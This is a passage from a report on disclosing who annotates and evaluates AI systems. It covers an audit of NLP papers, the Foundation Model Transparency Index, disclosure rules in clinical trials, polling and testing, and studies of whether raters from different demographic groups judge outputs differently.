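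Papers identified the source of their annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. The source counted as identified even if the paper named only a broad group, such as "crowdworkers", "students" or "the authors". Demographic details were much rarer, according to the counts that Kunilovskaya and colleagues give for each period.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
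|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Nationality (country of birth) | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Specific pay rate | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |

Since 2022, researchers have reported annotators' ages and genders more often, but still for fewer than one task in ten. They report pay rates about four times as often as gender. The reporting rate for country of residence has barely changed, and the 13.9% figure is generous because it counts indirect clues, such as a job at an American university.

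The audit's figures for expertise and education need similar care. It counts annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but nearly half of those are tasks that the model judged to need no special knowledge. It counts education as reported for about 40% of tasks, but the coding rules marked roughly four-fifths of those automatically because the paper called its annotators experts. The rest, only about 8% of all tasks, come from papers that stated a degree level or field of study.

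Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be higher than the true rates across the field, because a search for words like "manual annotation" favours papers that emphasise their human annotators. They also point out that some researchers may have collected details but decided that publishing them was unnecessary or unsafe for the annotators.

Full reporting doesn't take much space. As an example of good practice, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce two paragraphs from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on detecting online attacks. Haber and colleagues hired 14 annotators through Upwork. Ten were women and four were men; eight were aged 18 to 29 and six were aged 30 to 39. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one declined to answer, and all lived mainly in their own country. Twelve spoke Indonesian at a native or near-native level. The annotators described their ethnicity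 in their own words, which made it possible to distinguish Javanese, Minang and Gorontalo annotators, whom a standard form would probably have grouped as Asian.

These details are useful because the comments came from social media in Singapore, but at least 13 of the 14 annotators were not Singaporean and did not live there. Readers could not have known this if the paper had mentioned only "14 trained annotators from Upwork". The annotators may still have been well suited to the work, much of which depended on reading Malay or Indonesian, but anyone planning to use the data for a filter in Singapore can see the mismatch and test for it.

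### Scoring the papers

To follow reporting over time, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a Reportage Score, which is the number of details a paper reports divided by the number that apply to the task. Ten details apply to every task:

- the source of the annotators
- their training
- their expertise
- their language proficiency
- their education
- their pay
- how many annotators there were
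- how many items they labelled
- whether the guidelines are available
- whether the researchers filtered the results

Other details count only where they apply. For example, a paper with one annotator doesn't lose points for not reporting agreement between annotators.

Suppose a researcher asks one linguistics student to check 100 machine-written summaries, and the paper reports only the student's course and the number of summaries. That description covers five of the ten applicable details (source, expertise, education, number of annotators and number of items), so it scores 0.5. If the student had been labelling tweets as offensive, five more details would apply: age, gender, country of birth, country of residence and political orientation. The same description would then score 5 out of 15, or 0.33.

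Those five demographic details count toward the score only for papers about subjective language and social meaning, such as work on hate speech, humour or political stance. This makes sense for many tasks, since a translator's age rarely matters. But a paper in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers would probably fall under open-ended generation, a separate topic, so it could get full marks without reporting annotators' age, gender or nationality, even though companies use this kind of judgment to train chatbots. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how much readers know about annotators' backgrounds.

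Papers on subjective topics mention annotators' demographics and language background somewhat more often than other papers do, but fewer than 35% state whether annotators were native speakers, and their reporting is no better overall. This may be partly because the score for these papers includes five extra details that hardly any of them provide. Annotators' backgrounds are most likely to affect the results in these papers, but most readers cannot find out what those backgrounds were.

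Reporting is weakest when people evaluate a model's output, which was the purpose of about half the tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers describing these evaluations left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers describing a new dataset did. This gap lasted throughout the eight years studied. In a statistical model that included both factors, the purpose of the annotation predicted reporting much more strongly than the year of publication did.

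This may be because other researchers will examine and reuse a dataset, while a human evaluation is often just a paragraph near the end of a paper about something else. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that some researchers rate their own systems without saying so. That would be a more serious omission than leaving out the raters' age range, because researchers who know which answers came from their own system have a reason to prefer them.

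### The effect of the ACL checklist

The introduction of the Responsible NLP checklist in 2022 gave Kunilovskaya and colleagues a chance to see whether a conference requirement improves reporting. They used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. The model has the form

score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after)

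where "after" is 0 up to 2021 and 1 from 2022. The coefficient b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, and d is how much that yearly improvement changed. If time is counted from 2022, c is the immediate jump.

Scores had been rising steadily since 2018. They shifted up modestly in 2022, with no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and then rose more slowly than before. By the end of the period they were below where the earlier trend would have put them.

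Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, helped by a similar checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2021. They also considered whether the growing number of poorly documented model evaluations had lowered the average, but reporting levelled off at about the same time for evaluations and for new datasets. The slowdown doesn't mean that the checklist made reporting worse, because a score that cannot exceed 1 has to level off eventually, and four years of rapid improvement from a low base would be hard to match in the next four.

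The checklist may have helped make conferences more alike, but it is hard to give it much credit. EMNLP papers already scored fairly well in 2018, while papers at ACL and especially NAACL started much lower and caught up. Most of the catching up happened before 2022, and the conferences adopted the checklist on different schedules during a wider reform of peer review.

The audit mostly covers the years before EMNLP 2025, when authors with accepted papers first had to publish their answers. Publishing the answers might have more effect than only asking the questions did, but the audit's data end too early to show whether it does.

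### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published since 2023. Companies can earn one point for each of 100 items about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

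That fall of 17 points exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for 2025, adding 55 new items, adapting 36 from old ones and keeping only nine unchanged. They also made some items stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Stanford HAI noted the change in criteria when it reported the two averages.

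The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and their average of 21.5 pulled the overall figure down. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, but individual changes varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. The other five fell by between 2 and 14 points.

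Companies also became less cooperative with the researchers. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), all 14 companies in that edition prepared their own reports, which often included information that was not previously public. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and only seven (30%) agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers wrote reports for another six from public sources, and those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own. Some of that gap must reflect information that exists but that outsiders could not find.

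A few changes are clear despite all this, because the same company stopped answering the same question. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta lost points too, including one for the instructions it gives to people who create training data. The evidence supports a real but moderate decline in disclosure among established companies, with severe declines at Meta and Mistral.

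One of the 100 items concerns the people who produce training data. For a company's five largest sources of new human-made data, it covers how the company pays the workers, where they are located and what labour protections they have. It does not cover their age, ethnicity, first language or expertise, and it leaves out people who only test the finished model. Of the details it covers, only location would help an outsider judge whether the workers resemble a model's users, and it would show only that the Nigerian-born annotator in London is based in Britain.

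IBM earned every available point for the resources that went into its model, so it met this item. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not meet it, because they earned none of the 12 points for how they acquire data, which include this item. Writer earned seven of the 12, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. With four points or fewer, the last four companies disclosed little about their human-made data, even if one of the points was for labour.

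AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points, but its score is hard to compare with IBM's because the company lists no data that people created or annotated for it. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, it gives its sources as public data, licensed data, data from its own products and data generated by models. Several companies had improved their scores in 2024 by making clear that they used no human labour, and so had no annotators to describe. If some of AI21's data came from another developer's model, though, the people who trained that model may still have influenced AI21's model.

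Under the 2025 rules, Wan and colleagues also generally gave credit to a company that did not know an answer but named the supplier that did, or that explained which contract prevented it from answering. This is fair to a company that rents computers and cannot measure their electricity use. For questions about labour, the same rule would let a developer earn the point by naming the firm that hires its annotators, even if readers learned nothing about where the annotators live.

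Some companies give commercial reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages. Google argued that details of its training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. These are reasonable grounds for withholding suppliers' names or the exact instructions given to annotators. They are much less convincing for the countries, languages and age ranges of a few thousand raters, which would be of little use to a competitor.

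## Disclosure rules in clinical trials, surveys, testing and medical imaging

Fields such as medicine and opinion polling have had disclosure rules long enough to show roughly what the rules can achieve. Most of the rules cover the people a researcher studies, such as patients in a drug trial or respondents to a poll. Others cover people whose judgments others rely on, such as examiners who mark essays and radiologists who read scans. AI evaluators are more like the examiners and radiologists, but the evidence about the effects of disclosure is much better for rules about patients.

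### Patients in drug trials

In the United States, the main rule concerns ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies. Companies and researchers who test drugs or devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration must usually post their results there within a year of completing a trial. Early (Phase 1) drug trials are exempt. The regulation, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a table of participants' characteristics, including age, sex or gender, race and ethnicity. The table must cover the whole trial and each arm, meaning each group of participants who receive the same treatment.

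The registry's standard form for this, the *Baseline Characteristics Template* (2017), has seven rows for race, the last of which is "Unknown or Not Reported", and a separate section for the countries where participants enrolled. If OpenAI had described its InstructGPT contractors on a form like this, the "unknown" row would have shown readers at once that more than half had not answered the survey.

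The rule has a large gap, however, because a team that never asked about race or ethnicity has nothing to report, as with CrowdWorkSheets. The National Library of Medicine's *Baseline Characteristics Introduction*, a set of training slides, lists race and ethnicity only "if collected under the protocol", meaning the trial's written plan. When HHS, the US health department, issued the rule, it explained that it was not telling researchers what data to collect.

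Researchers must post the trial's results for each arm, but they don't have to break them down by race. A reader may learn that 8% of participants were Black without learning whether the drug worked equally well for them. But an application to the FDA to sell a new drug must present safety and effectiveness data by race, gender and age, according to the agency's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024).

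Some of that information reaches the public through Drug Trials Snapshots, short web pages that the FDA has published since 2015 on newly approved drugs. Each one gives the sex, race and age of participants in the main trials and describes any differences between groups in benefits or side effects, though there are often too few participants to tell whether the groups differ. *Despite the FDA's Five-Year Plan, Black Patients Remain Inadequately Represented in Clinical Trials for Drugs* (Green and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than a fifth of the new drugs examined had data on benefits or side effects for Black patients.

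### How often trials report race

The largest study of race reporting, *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials* (Turner, Steinberg and colleagues, 2022), examined every US trial registered between March 2000 and March 2020. Of the 20,692 trials with results, only 8,871 (43%) gave any data on race or ethnicity. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials*, a meta-analysis of 2,977 trials from 2008 to 2019, found that 53% reported race and 36% reported ethnicity.

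These averages include many trials from before the current rule took effect in January 2017. *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Dementia Clinical Trials Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that every dementia trial that omitted race and ethnicity dated from 2015 or earlier. The improvement began slightly too early for the rule to explain all of it, though researchers may have prepared for the rule after the health department published the final text in September 2016.

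Researchers also seem to report more consistently on a form than in their own words. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* compared journal articles on children's trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the same programme's registry records. Race appeared in 160 of 185 articles (86.5%) and 77 of 82 registry records (93.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. But the articles used 43 sets of racial categories. The most common was "Black, White, or other", and 12 articles gave only the number of white children. Only three of the 160 articles used the five categories that NIH requires, compared with 61 of the 77 registry records.

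This is a strong argument for a standard form, because readers cannot add up or compare figures that authors group differently. AI papers have the same problem when one describes its annotators as "mostly Western" and another lists their nationalities.

Many trial results go unreported even when the law requires them to be posted. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had posted no results, and in March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000, followed by $10,000 a day if the results are still missing 30 days after a formal notice. The FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013 but had not fined anyone, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026).

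### Whether disclosure changed who took part

Better reporting doesn't necessarily make trials more representative, and the evidence that it has done so is weak. *Demographic Representation in Clinical Trials for Transthyretin-Associated Cardiac Amyloidosis* compared trials for one heart disease before and after the 2017 rule. The earlier trials enrolled 652 Black participants, 29% of the expected 2,242. The later trials enrolled 63, or 13% of the expected 502. White enrollment rose from 79% to 88% of the expected number.

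The race counts in that study cover only about 70% of participants in each period, judging by the totals for men and women. The rest either belonged to other groups or had no race recorded. If they are left out, the Black share still fell, from about 10% to 4%. The study covers a single disease, and a few large trials could account for the fall, but the results don't suggest that the rule helped.

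*Racial and Ethnic Representation in Preventive Intervention Research* describes a review of depression treatment trials from 1981 to 2016, which found that reporting improved over time but young people from ethnic minorities remained under-represented. In the FDA's yearly summaries of Drug Trials Snapshots, Black people made up 5% of participants in 2015 and 8% in 2020. The increase may be progress, but it can't be attributed to the Snapshots because the diseases and countries involved change from year to year.

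A sponsor fills in the registry's table after the trial has finished, when it is too late to recruit anyone else. Publishing the table might embarrass the sponsor into recruiting differently next time, but it doesn't fund more hospital interpreters or open a trial site in another neighbourhood.

### Diversity action plans

In December 2022 Congress tried to influence recruitment earlier, with a law requiring sponsors of most late-stage drug trials, and of many device studies, to send the FDA a diversity action plan. The plan had to set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, justify them, and explain how the sponsor would reach them. The FDA would report to Congress each year on whether sponsors had met their goals.

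Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, sponsors set enrollment goals by starting with the people in the United States who have the disease and are expected to use the product. If 30% of them are Black, a trial of 400 people would aim for about 120 Black participants. A sponsor may set a goal above a group's share if it suspects that the group responds differently, so that the trial has enough participants to find out. For a product meant for nearly everyone, such as a preventive vaccine, the sponsor may use census figures for the whole population.

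The FDA expected each diversity action plan to take 100 hours to prepare and predicted 240 plans a year for drugs and biological products, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Will Take 100 Hours To Prepare*. Together, the plans would have taken 24,000 hours a year, not counting recruitment.

The law firm Reed Smith could not tell how the FDA would enforce the requirement against a sponsor that had been denied a waiver and then missed its goals. An FDA official suggested that sponsors who ignored their plans could face an advisory committee, where outside experts discuss a product before approval, or have to do another study after approval, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be 'Very Rare'*. A delayed approval would probably worry a drug company much more than a $10,000 fine. The draft guidance only "strongly encourages" sponsors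 to share details of their plans, so the public had no guaranteed access to them, according to Citeline's *Diversity Action Plans Should Be Brief And Waiver Requests Filed Early*.

No one has yet had to submit a diversity action plan, because the duty starts 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance, which it has not done. In January 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order against diversity programmes, the agency removed the draft guidance from its website. It also took down two related documents without public notice, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025). The draft returned in February after a court order, and the FDA's page for it now carries a disclaimer in which the administration rejects the page. The FDA missed the legal deadline of 26 June 2025 for the final version.

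In December 2025 the FDA instead finalised *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends enrolling people who resemble a drug's likely users in sex, race, ethnicity, age, disability, weight and other illnesses. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) points out that the document no longer mentions diversity and does not require action plans.

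Congress has not repealed the law. In a 2026 report, a House committee told the FDA to keep implementing it, although such reports are not binding (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). In July, AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) said it was unresolved whether final guidance would appear. In August there was still no final guidance, and therefore no penalty for failing to submit a plan, according to *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026) by Decentrialz, a company that recruits trial participants.

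Many sponsors wrote plans anyway. The FDA's *Diversity Action Plans Summary* counts 139 voluntary plans in the 2023 financial year and 206 in 2024. Sponsors presumably expected the requirement to take effect, so these figures don't show how many would have volunteered without it. The report has no data on whether the trials met their goals, because no approved product was yet subject to that part of the law. The plans' effect on enrolment is therefore unmeasured.

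Because the duty depended on a later document, the agency could prevent it from starting by not finishing that document. A similar rule for AI would have the same weakness if it also depended on a later document.

King & Spalding points out that the FDA has not explained how to tell a real difference between groups from chance, a problem that would have remained even if the plans had gone ahead. Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 10% of people, and a trial of 400 includes 32 Black participants. About three of them should have the side effect. If six do, the rate looks nearly twice as high, but six or more cases would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A developer that found six complaints among 32 Nigerian raters would face the same problem.

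### Respondents to polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has a code of ethics that tells its members what to publish with survey results. Since 2014 it has also run a Transparency Initiative, whose members are polling organisations that agree to disclose much the same information whenever they release a poll. The main items are:

- who paid for the survey and who carried it out
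- the exact wording of the questions
- the population that the survey is about
- how the pollster found and recruited its sample
- how it contacted people, in which languages and on which dates
- the sample size and the precision of the results
- how it weighted the data
- how it checked the quality of the answers
- the survey's general limitations

The code mainly requires pollsters to disclose how they chose people and how they corrected for those they missed, usually by weighting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. It does not require a table of respondents' ages and ethnicities. A description of AI raters written to this standard would name the population they were supposed to represent, which company reports rarely do.

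Weighting can change a result considerably. In 2016 *The New York Times* gave four teams of pollsters the raw answers from its poll of 867 likely voters in Florida. Including the newspaper's own estimate, the results ranged from a four-point lead for Hillary Clinton to a one-point lead for Donald Trump. All five estimates came from the same people, so a table of demographics would have been identical for each. Readers also needed to know what each team had done with the answers, as do readers of preference data.

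Pollsters who disclose more seem to be more accurate. From 2014, FiveThirtyEight, a website that rated pollsters on their past results, gave credit to firms that had joined the Transparency Initiative or a similar scheme, because such firms had performed better on average. But joining is voluntary, and careful firms have less to fear from showing their methods, so the difference could exist even if disclosure didn't improve anyone's work. AAPOR doesn't treat membership in the initiative as a judgment on the quality of a firm's methods.

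Disclosure also did not prevent, or fully explain, the polling errors of 2020. An AAPOR task force found that national polls in the last two weeks of the presidential campaign had overstated Joe Biden's lead by an average of 3.9 points. The task force had unusually good access to information about pollsters' methods and could rule out several explanations, including a general failure to weight by education, but it could not establish the cause. One possibility was that the Trump supporters who answered polls differed from those who didn't, even within the same demographic group.

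That possibility is worrying for AI evaluation too, because people who sign up to rate chatbots for money may differ from others of the same age, sex and nationality, perhaps by being more comfortable with technology. A demographic table would not reveal this difference, even if it showed a perfect match on those three traits.

Pollsters who break disclosure rules mostly risk damage to their reputations. In 2009, for example, the American Association for Public Opinion Research publicly criticised Strategic Vision, an Atlanta firm, for refusing to disclose basic facts about its polls before the 2008 primaries. Such criticism can work when journalists and other pollsters are paying attention. AI companies seem less likely to face the same pressure over the raters of one model, unless customers start asking about them.

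### Volunteers in psychology

Psychologists often want to generalize from a few dozen students to people in general. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality* that every empirical paper state which population its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. The statement should cover the study's materials and procedures as well as its participants. If the authors know of no other feature that matters, they should say so.

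For example, researchers who tested American undergraduates might state that they expect a visual illusion to work on any adult with normal eyesight, but expect a finding about attitudes to marriage to hold only among American students. Another laboratory could then test each claim on people from the stated population. If the effect disappeared, the original claim was probably too broad. Without such a statement, the first team could always reply that the new participants came from the wrong population.

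A developer could write a similar statement about its raters. It might say that it expects their judgments of politeness to hold for adults who use English at work in Britain, that it expects their checks of arithmetic to hold anywhere, and that it has no evidence about Nigerian Pidgin. This would take one paragraph and reveal nothing personal about any rater. A bank in Lagos would find it more directly useful than a table of ages, because it would include the developer's own view of the limits of the evidence.

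Developers could claim whatever they liked in such a statement. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed it for researchers, who expect others to repeat their work and may be embarrassed by the result. A company selling a chatbot in 50 countries has a strong reason to claim that its ratings apply in all of them. The statement would limit what the company claims only if outsiders could test those claims.

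### Judges in educational testing

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, has separate requirements for describing test takers and judges. A developer that studies how a test works on a sample of people should describe their main sociodemographic characteristics in as much detail as is practical and permissible. If the evidence depends on expert judges or raters, the developer should describe their qualifications and experience, how it chose and trained them, whether they worked independently, and how closely they agreed.

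The Standards also call for demographic information about one group of judges, the experts who review test questions and scoring criteria before anyone uses them. Part of their job is to notice content that puts some candidates at an unfair disadvantage. For example, a panel of keen skiers could easily miss that a reading passage makes sense only to people who have been skiing. This is the closest precedent for recording the demographics of AI evaluators, especially red-teamers, whose work also depends on noticing problems that others would overlook.

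For people who mark essays, the Standards mostly cover selection, training and monitoring. Testing organisations often mix in essays that already have an agreed score, without telling the marker which ones they are. If a marker starts giving these essays unusually high or low scores, the organisation can retrain or remove that person. These checks measure how each marker scores, while a description of the marker's background would give at best a rough guess.

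AI developers could use the same method, and some already include test items with known answers. The method suits the role that Coyne calls extension, but it would be a poor way to choose people whose own opinions are wanted, because anyone whose score differed from the agreed one would look like a bad marker.

Some tests have a pass mark set by a panel of judges. Developers commonly use the Angoff method, in which each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. On a test of 50 questions, one judge's probabilities might add up to 31 and another's to 35. If they were the only two judges, the pass mark would be the average, 33.

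A different panel could set a different mark, and there is no answer key to check either one against. American states often publish the gender, ethnicity, region and professional experience of the teachers on these panels, presumably because the public has a stake in who decides. The same reason for disclosure applies to AI evaluators who have what Coyne calls authority.

The Standards are voluntary, but the US Department of Education draws on them when it reviews the tests that states use in schools. A state that cannot describe its judges may therefore have to supply more evidence.

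### Readers of medical images

Radiologists can disagree widely about the same scan. In a 1994 study, Elmore and colleagues asked ten radiologists to read mammograms from 150 women. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for anywhere from 11% to 65% of the women who did not have cancer. All ten were practising radiologists, so listing their professional titles would have given little hint of this variation.

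Reporting rules for medical imaging concentrate on qualifications. STARD is a checklist for papers on the accuracy of diagnostic tests. The original 2003 version included an item on the number, training and expertise of the people who carried out and read the tests. The 2015 revision has no separate item for this, but it includes one on describing each test in enough detail for others to repeat it. It also covers what else the people reading the test knew about the patient, since a radiologist who has seen the biopsy result may look harder for a tumour.

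CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, is closer to this report's subject because it covers annotators. Under the checklist, researchers should explain where the annotations came from, what qualifications and preparation the annotators had, how much the annotators disagreed and how the disagreements were resolved. STARD and CLAIM both list patients' demographics among the items to report, but not the demographics of the people reading the scans.

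This is reasonable for most medical images. Whether a patient has cancer is a question of fact that a biopsy or a later scan can often answer, so a radiologist's ethnicity should matter much less than years of practice with mammograms. This reasoning doesn't apply to judging whether a chatbot's advice to a grieving widow is respectful.

The FDA asks manufacturers for similar information when they want to sell software that helps radiologists find disease. In a typical study, several radiologists read the same set of scans, once with the software and once without. The FDA asks how many took part, what specialty and experience they had, and how the company trained them. If other clinicians decided which scans really showed disease, it also asks for their number and qualifications.

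These studies also aim for radiologists who represent the intended users in expertise, whatever their demographics. If the company intends to sell the software to general radiologists, general radiologists should take part, since breast-imaging specialists might do well without it. The statistical analysis treats both the scans and the radiologists as samples, so that the conclusion can apply to radiologists outside the study. A company could similarly test an AI legal assistant with ordinary solicitors instead of leading experts in contract law.

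The measured effect of the checklists is positive but modest. *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Korevaar et al., 2015) found that papers from 2012 reported an average of 15.3 of STARD's 25 items, up from 11.9 in papers from 2000. As with the ACL checklist, some of that improvement might have happened anyway. The figures also measure how well authors described their studies, not how well radiologists read scans.

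### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Who discloses, and to whom | Detail about people | Penalty | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Trial sponsors and researchers, to the public | Age, sex or gender; race and ethnicity if collected | Fines; none imposed by April 2026 | More complete reporting in some fields, no clear gain in representation |
| Drug Trials Snapshots | FDA, to the public, using companies' data | Sex, race, age and any differences in results | No separate penalty | Unclear |
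| Diversity action plans | Trial sponsors, to the FDA | Enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group | Duty not yet in force | None yet |
| AAPOR code and Transparency Initiative | Pollsters, to the public | Population, recruitment and weighting | Public criticism | Participating firms more accurate, but they chose to join |
| Constraints on generality | Authors, to readers | Target population, with reasons | None | Unknown |
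| Testing Standards | Test developers, to test users and reviewers | Judges' qualifications; also demographics for question reviewers | No direct penalty | Unknown |
| STARD and CLAIM | Authors, to journals and readers | Mainly readers' or annotators' expertise | Journal may ask for changes | STARD: modestly better reporting |
| FDA reader studies | Device makers, to the FDA | Readers' number, specialty and experience | FDA may refuse to allow sale | Unknown |

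The disclosure rules for judges mainly cover their qualifications, training and agreement with one another. They cover demographics only for people who review test questions, whose backgrounds could plausibly affect what they notice. A developer following these precedents would therefore record expertise for every evaluator, and demographics for those whose task depends on taste, offence or local knowledge.

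Formal penalties seem to affect disclosure less than whether anyone needs the information to make a decision. A trial sponsor can leave the public registry blank for years and probably avoid a fine, but it has a strong reason to give the FDA the data the agency requests before approving a product. Even without a new law, a large customer could have some of the same influence by refusing to buy a chatbot until the developer has described its evaluators.

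The FDA also uses more than one level of disclosure. Companies give it trial results by race, gender and age in their applications, and it publishes a short summary for patients but not individual records. The main obstacle to copying this for AI is that nobody is generally responsible for approving chatbots, as the FDA is for drugs.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug trial has a defined target population. The sponsor knows which disease the drug treats and can usually estimate how many patients are women, over 65, or Hispanic, so readers can compare the trial's participants with those patients. By contrast, people in many countries may use a general-purpose language model for unrelated tasks. Its developer may not know users' ages or ethnicities, and the mix of users changes as the model reaches new countries and other companies build it into their products.

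For vaccines, the FDA uses figures for the whole population, which works because the agency is concerned with one country. A global equivalent would be strange. Nigeria has nearly 3% of the world's people, so a pool of 1,000 raters matched to the world would include fewer than 30 Nigerians. A pool matched to the developer's current paying customers might include only two or three. For the bank in Lagos, even 30 would be far too few. Each pool would represent some population, and the developer would have to explain which one it had chosen and why.

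The racial categories used in US trials are also hard to apply in other countries. *Exploring Demographic Representation and Reporting in Lung Cancer Clinical Trials* reports difficulty interpreting the figures for Canada, where official statistics treat Arab as a separate group. The American form counts people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as white. It would also put Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa raters in one category, although a developer preparing a chatbot for Nigeria would want to tell them apart. A standard form for AI evaluators would probably need the same questions everywhere, with answer categories that vary by country.

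Another difference is that patients in a trial experience the drug's effects themselves, so researchers can measure a rise in blood pressure, for example, in the same people whose demographics they recorded. An evaluator usually judges an answer on someone else's behalf, and a rater whose judgments are used in training also changes the product. Users who rate a finished chatbot on their own questions are much closer to trial participants, so researchers can compare their demographics more directly with those of future users.

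Finally, a drug's formula stays much the same after approval, whereas developers update their models often. A trial record from 2020 may still describe the pills on sale today, but a record of the people who rated an AI model in 2025 may reveal little about its successor, especially if the developer has switched rater suppliers or replaced some of the raters with an AI judge.

The bank can avoid some of these problems because it has a target population. It knows, or can find out, how old its customers are and which languages they write to it in. It could recruit a few hundred of them to test the chatbot and publish a table comparing the testers with all its customers. The developer would still need to describe its own raters, but would no longer have to guess who would use the chatbot in Lagos.

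## Rating studies: do people from different groups judge AI outputs differently?

The link between people's backgrounds and their judgments is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can ask different people to rate the same things and compare the answers. Several teams, most of them at Google, have done this since 2023 with online comments, chatbot conversations and images. Groups differ on average in what they find offensive or unsafe, but the gaps are usually small, and people within a group disagree with one another a great deal.

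### Offensive comments and polite emails

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The annotators came from Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants. Prolific also supported the study, which matters because one of the paper's conclusions is that Prolific is a reliable source of annotations.

For one task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). After allowing for differences between the comments, Black raters scored them about 0.29 points higher than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Women and men differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, and education made no clear difference.

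Individuals differed much more than these averages suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was only 0.29. In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of emails, and alpha was 0.43. The gaps between groups were again small, with Black raters scoring the emails 0.13 points higher than White raters, and people with a college degree scoring them 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school education.

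The analysis makes these gaps look more certain than they are. It adjusts for the comment being rated but not for the person rating it. If a group has ten members and one is unusually strict, that person's 50 harsh scores count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the group. The estimated gaps may still be about right, but the very small p-values deserve little weight.

The paper also compares each racial group's average scores with the scores the same comments had received in an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and the paper suggests that the original annotators were probably mostly White. The gap could also result from having fewer ratings per comment from Black and Asian raters. Each comment had about nine ratings, so in a sample matched to the US population, perhaps six came from White raters and one or none from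 a Black rater. An average of six ratings is much steadier than a single rating, and when raters agree as little as these did, that difference alone could lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.4.

POPQUORN covers one country, while *D3CODE* covers 21. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people how offensive they found English-language comments from social media. They recruited more than 500 people in each of eight regions through an online survey panel, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Participants in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest.

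Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, reanalysed these data with a measure they call the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means people agree with members of their own group no more than with outsiders. To see whether a higher figure could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often a random group scored as high. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these figures. It was close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere, the region that includes China.

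The ratios make the effect of region sound larger than it is. North Americans' agreement with one another was 0.143, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.110. Both figures are close to zero, so one North American's opinion is a poor guide to another's, and only slightly better than the opinion of someone from elsewhere. Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because people were likely to disagree about them, so agreement on ordinary comments would presumably be higher.

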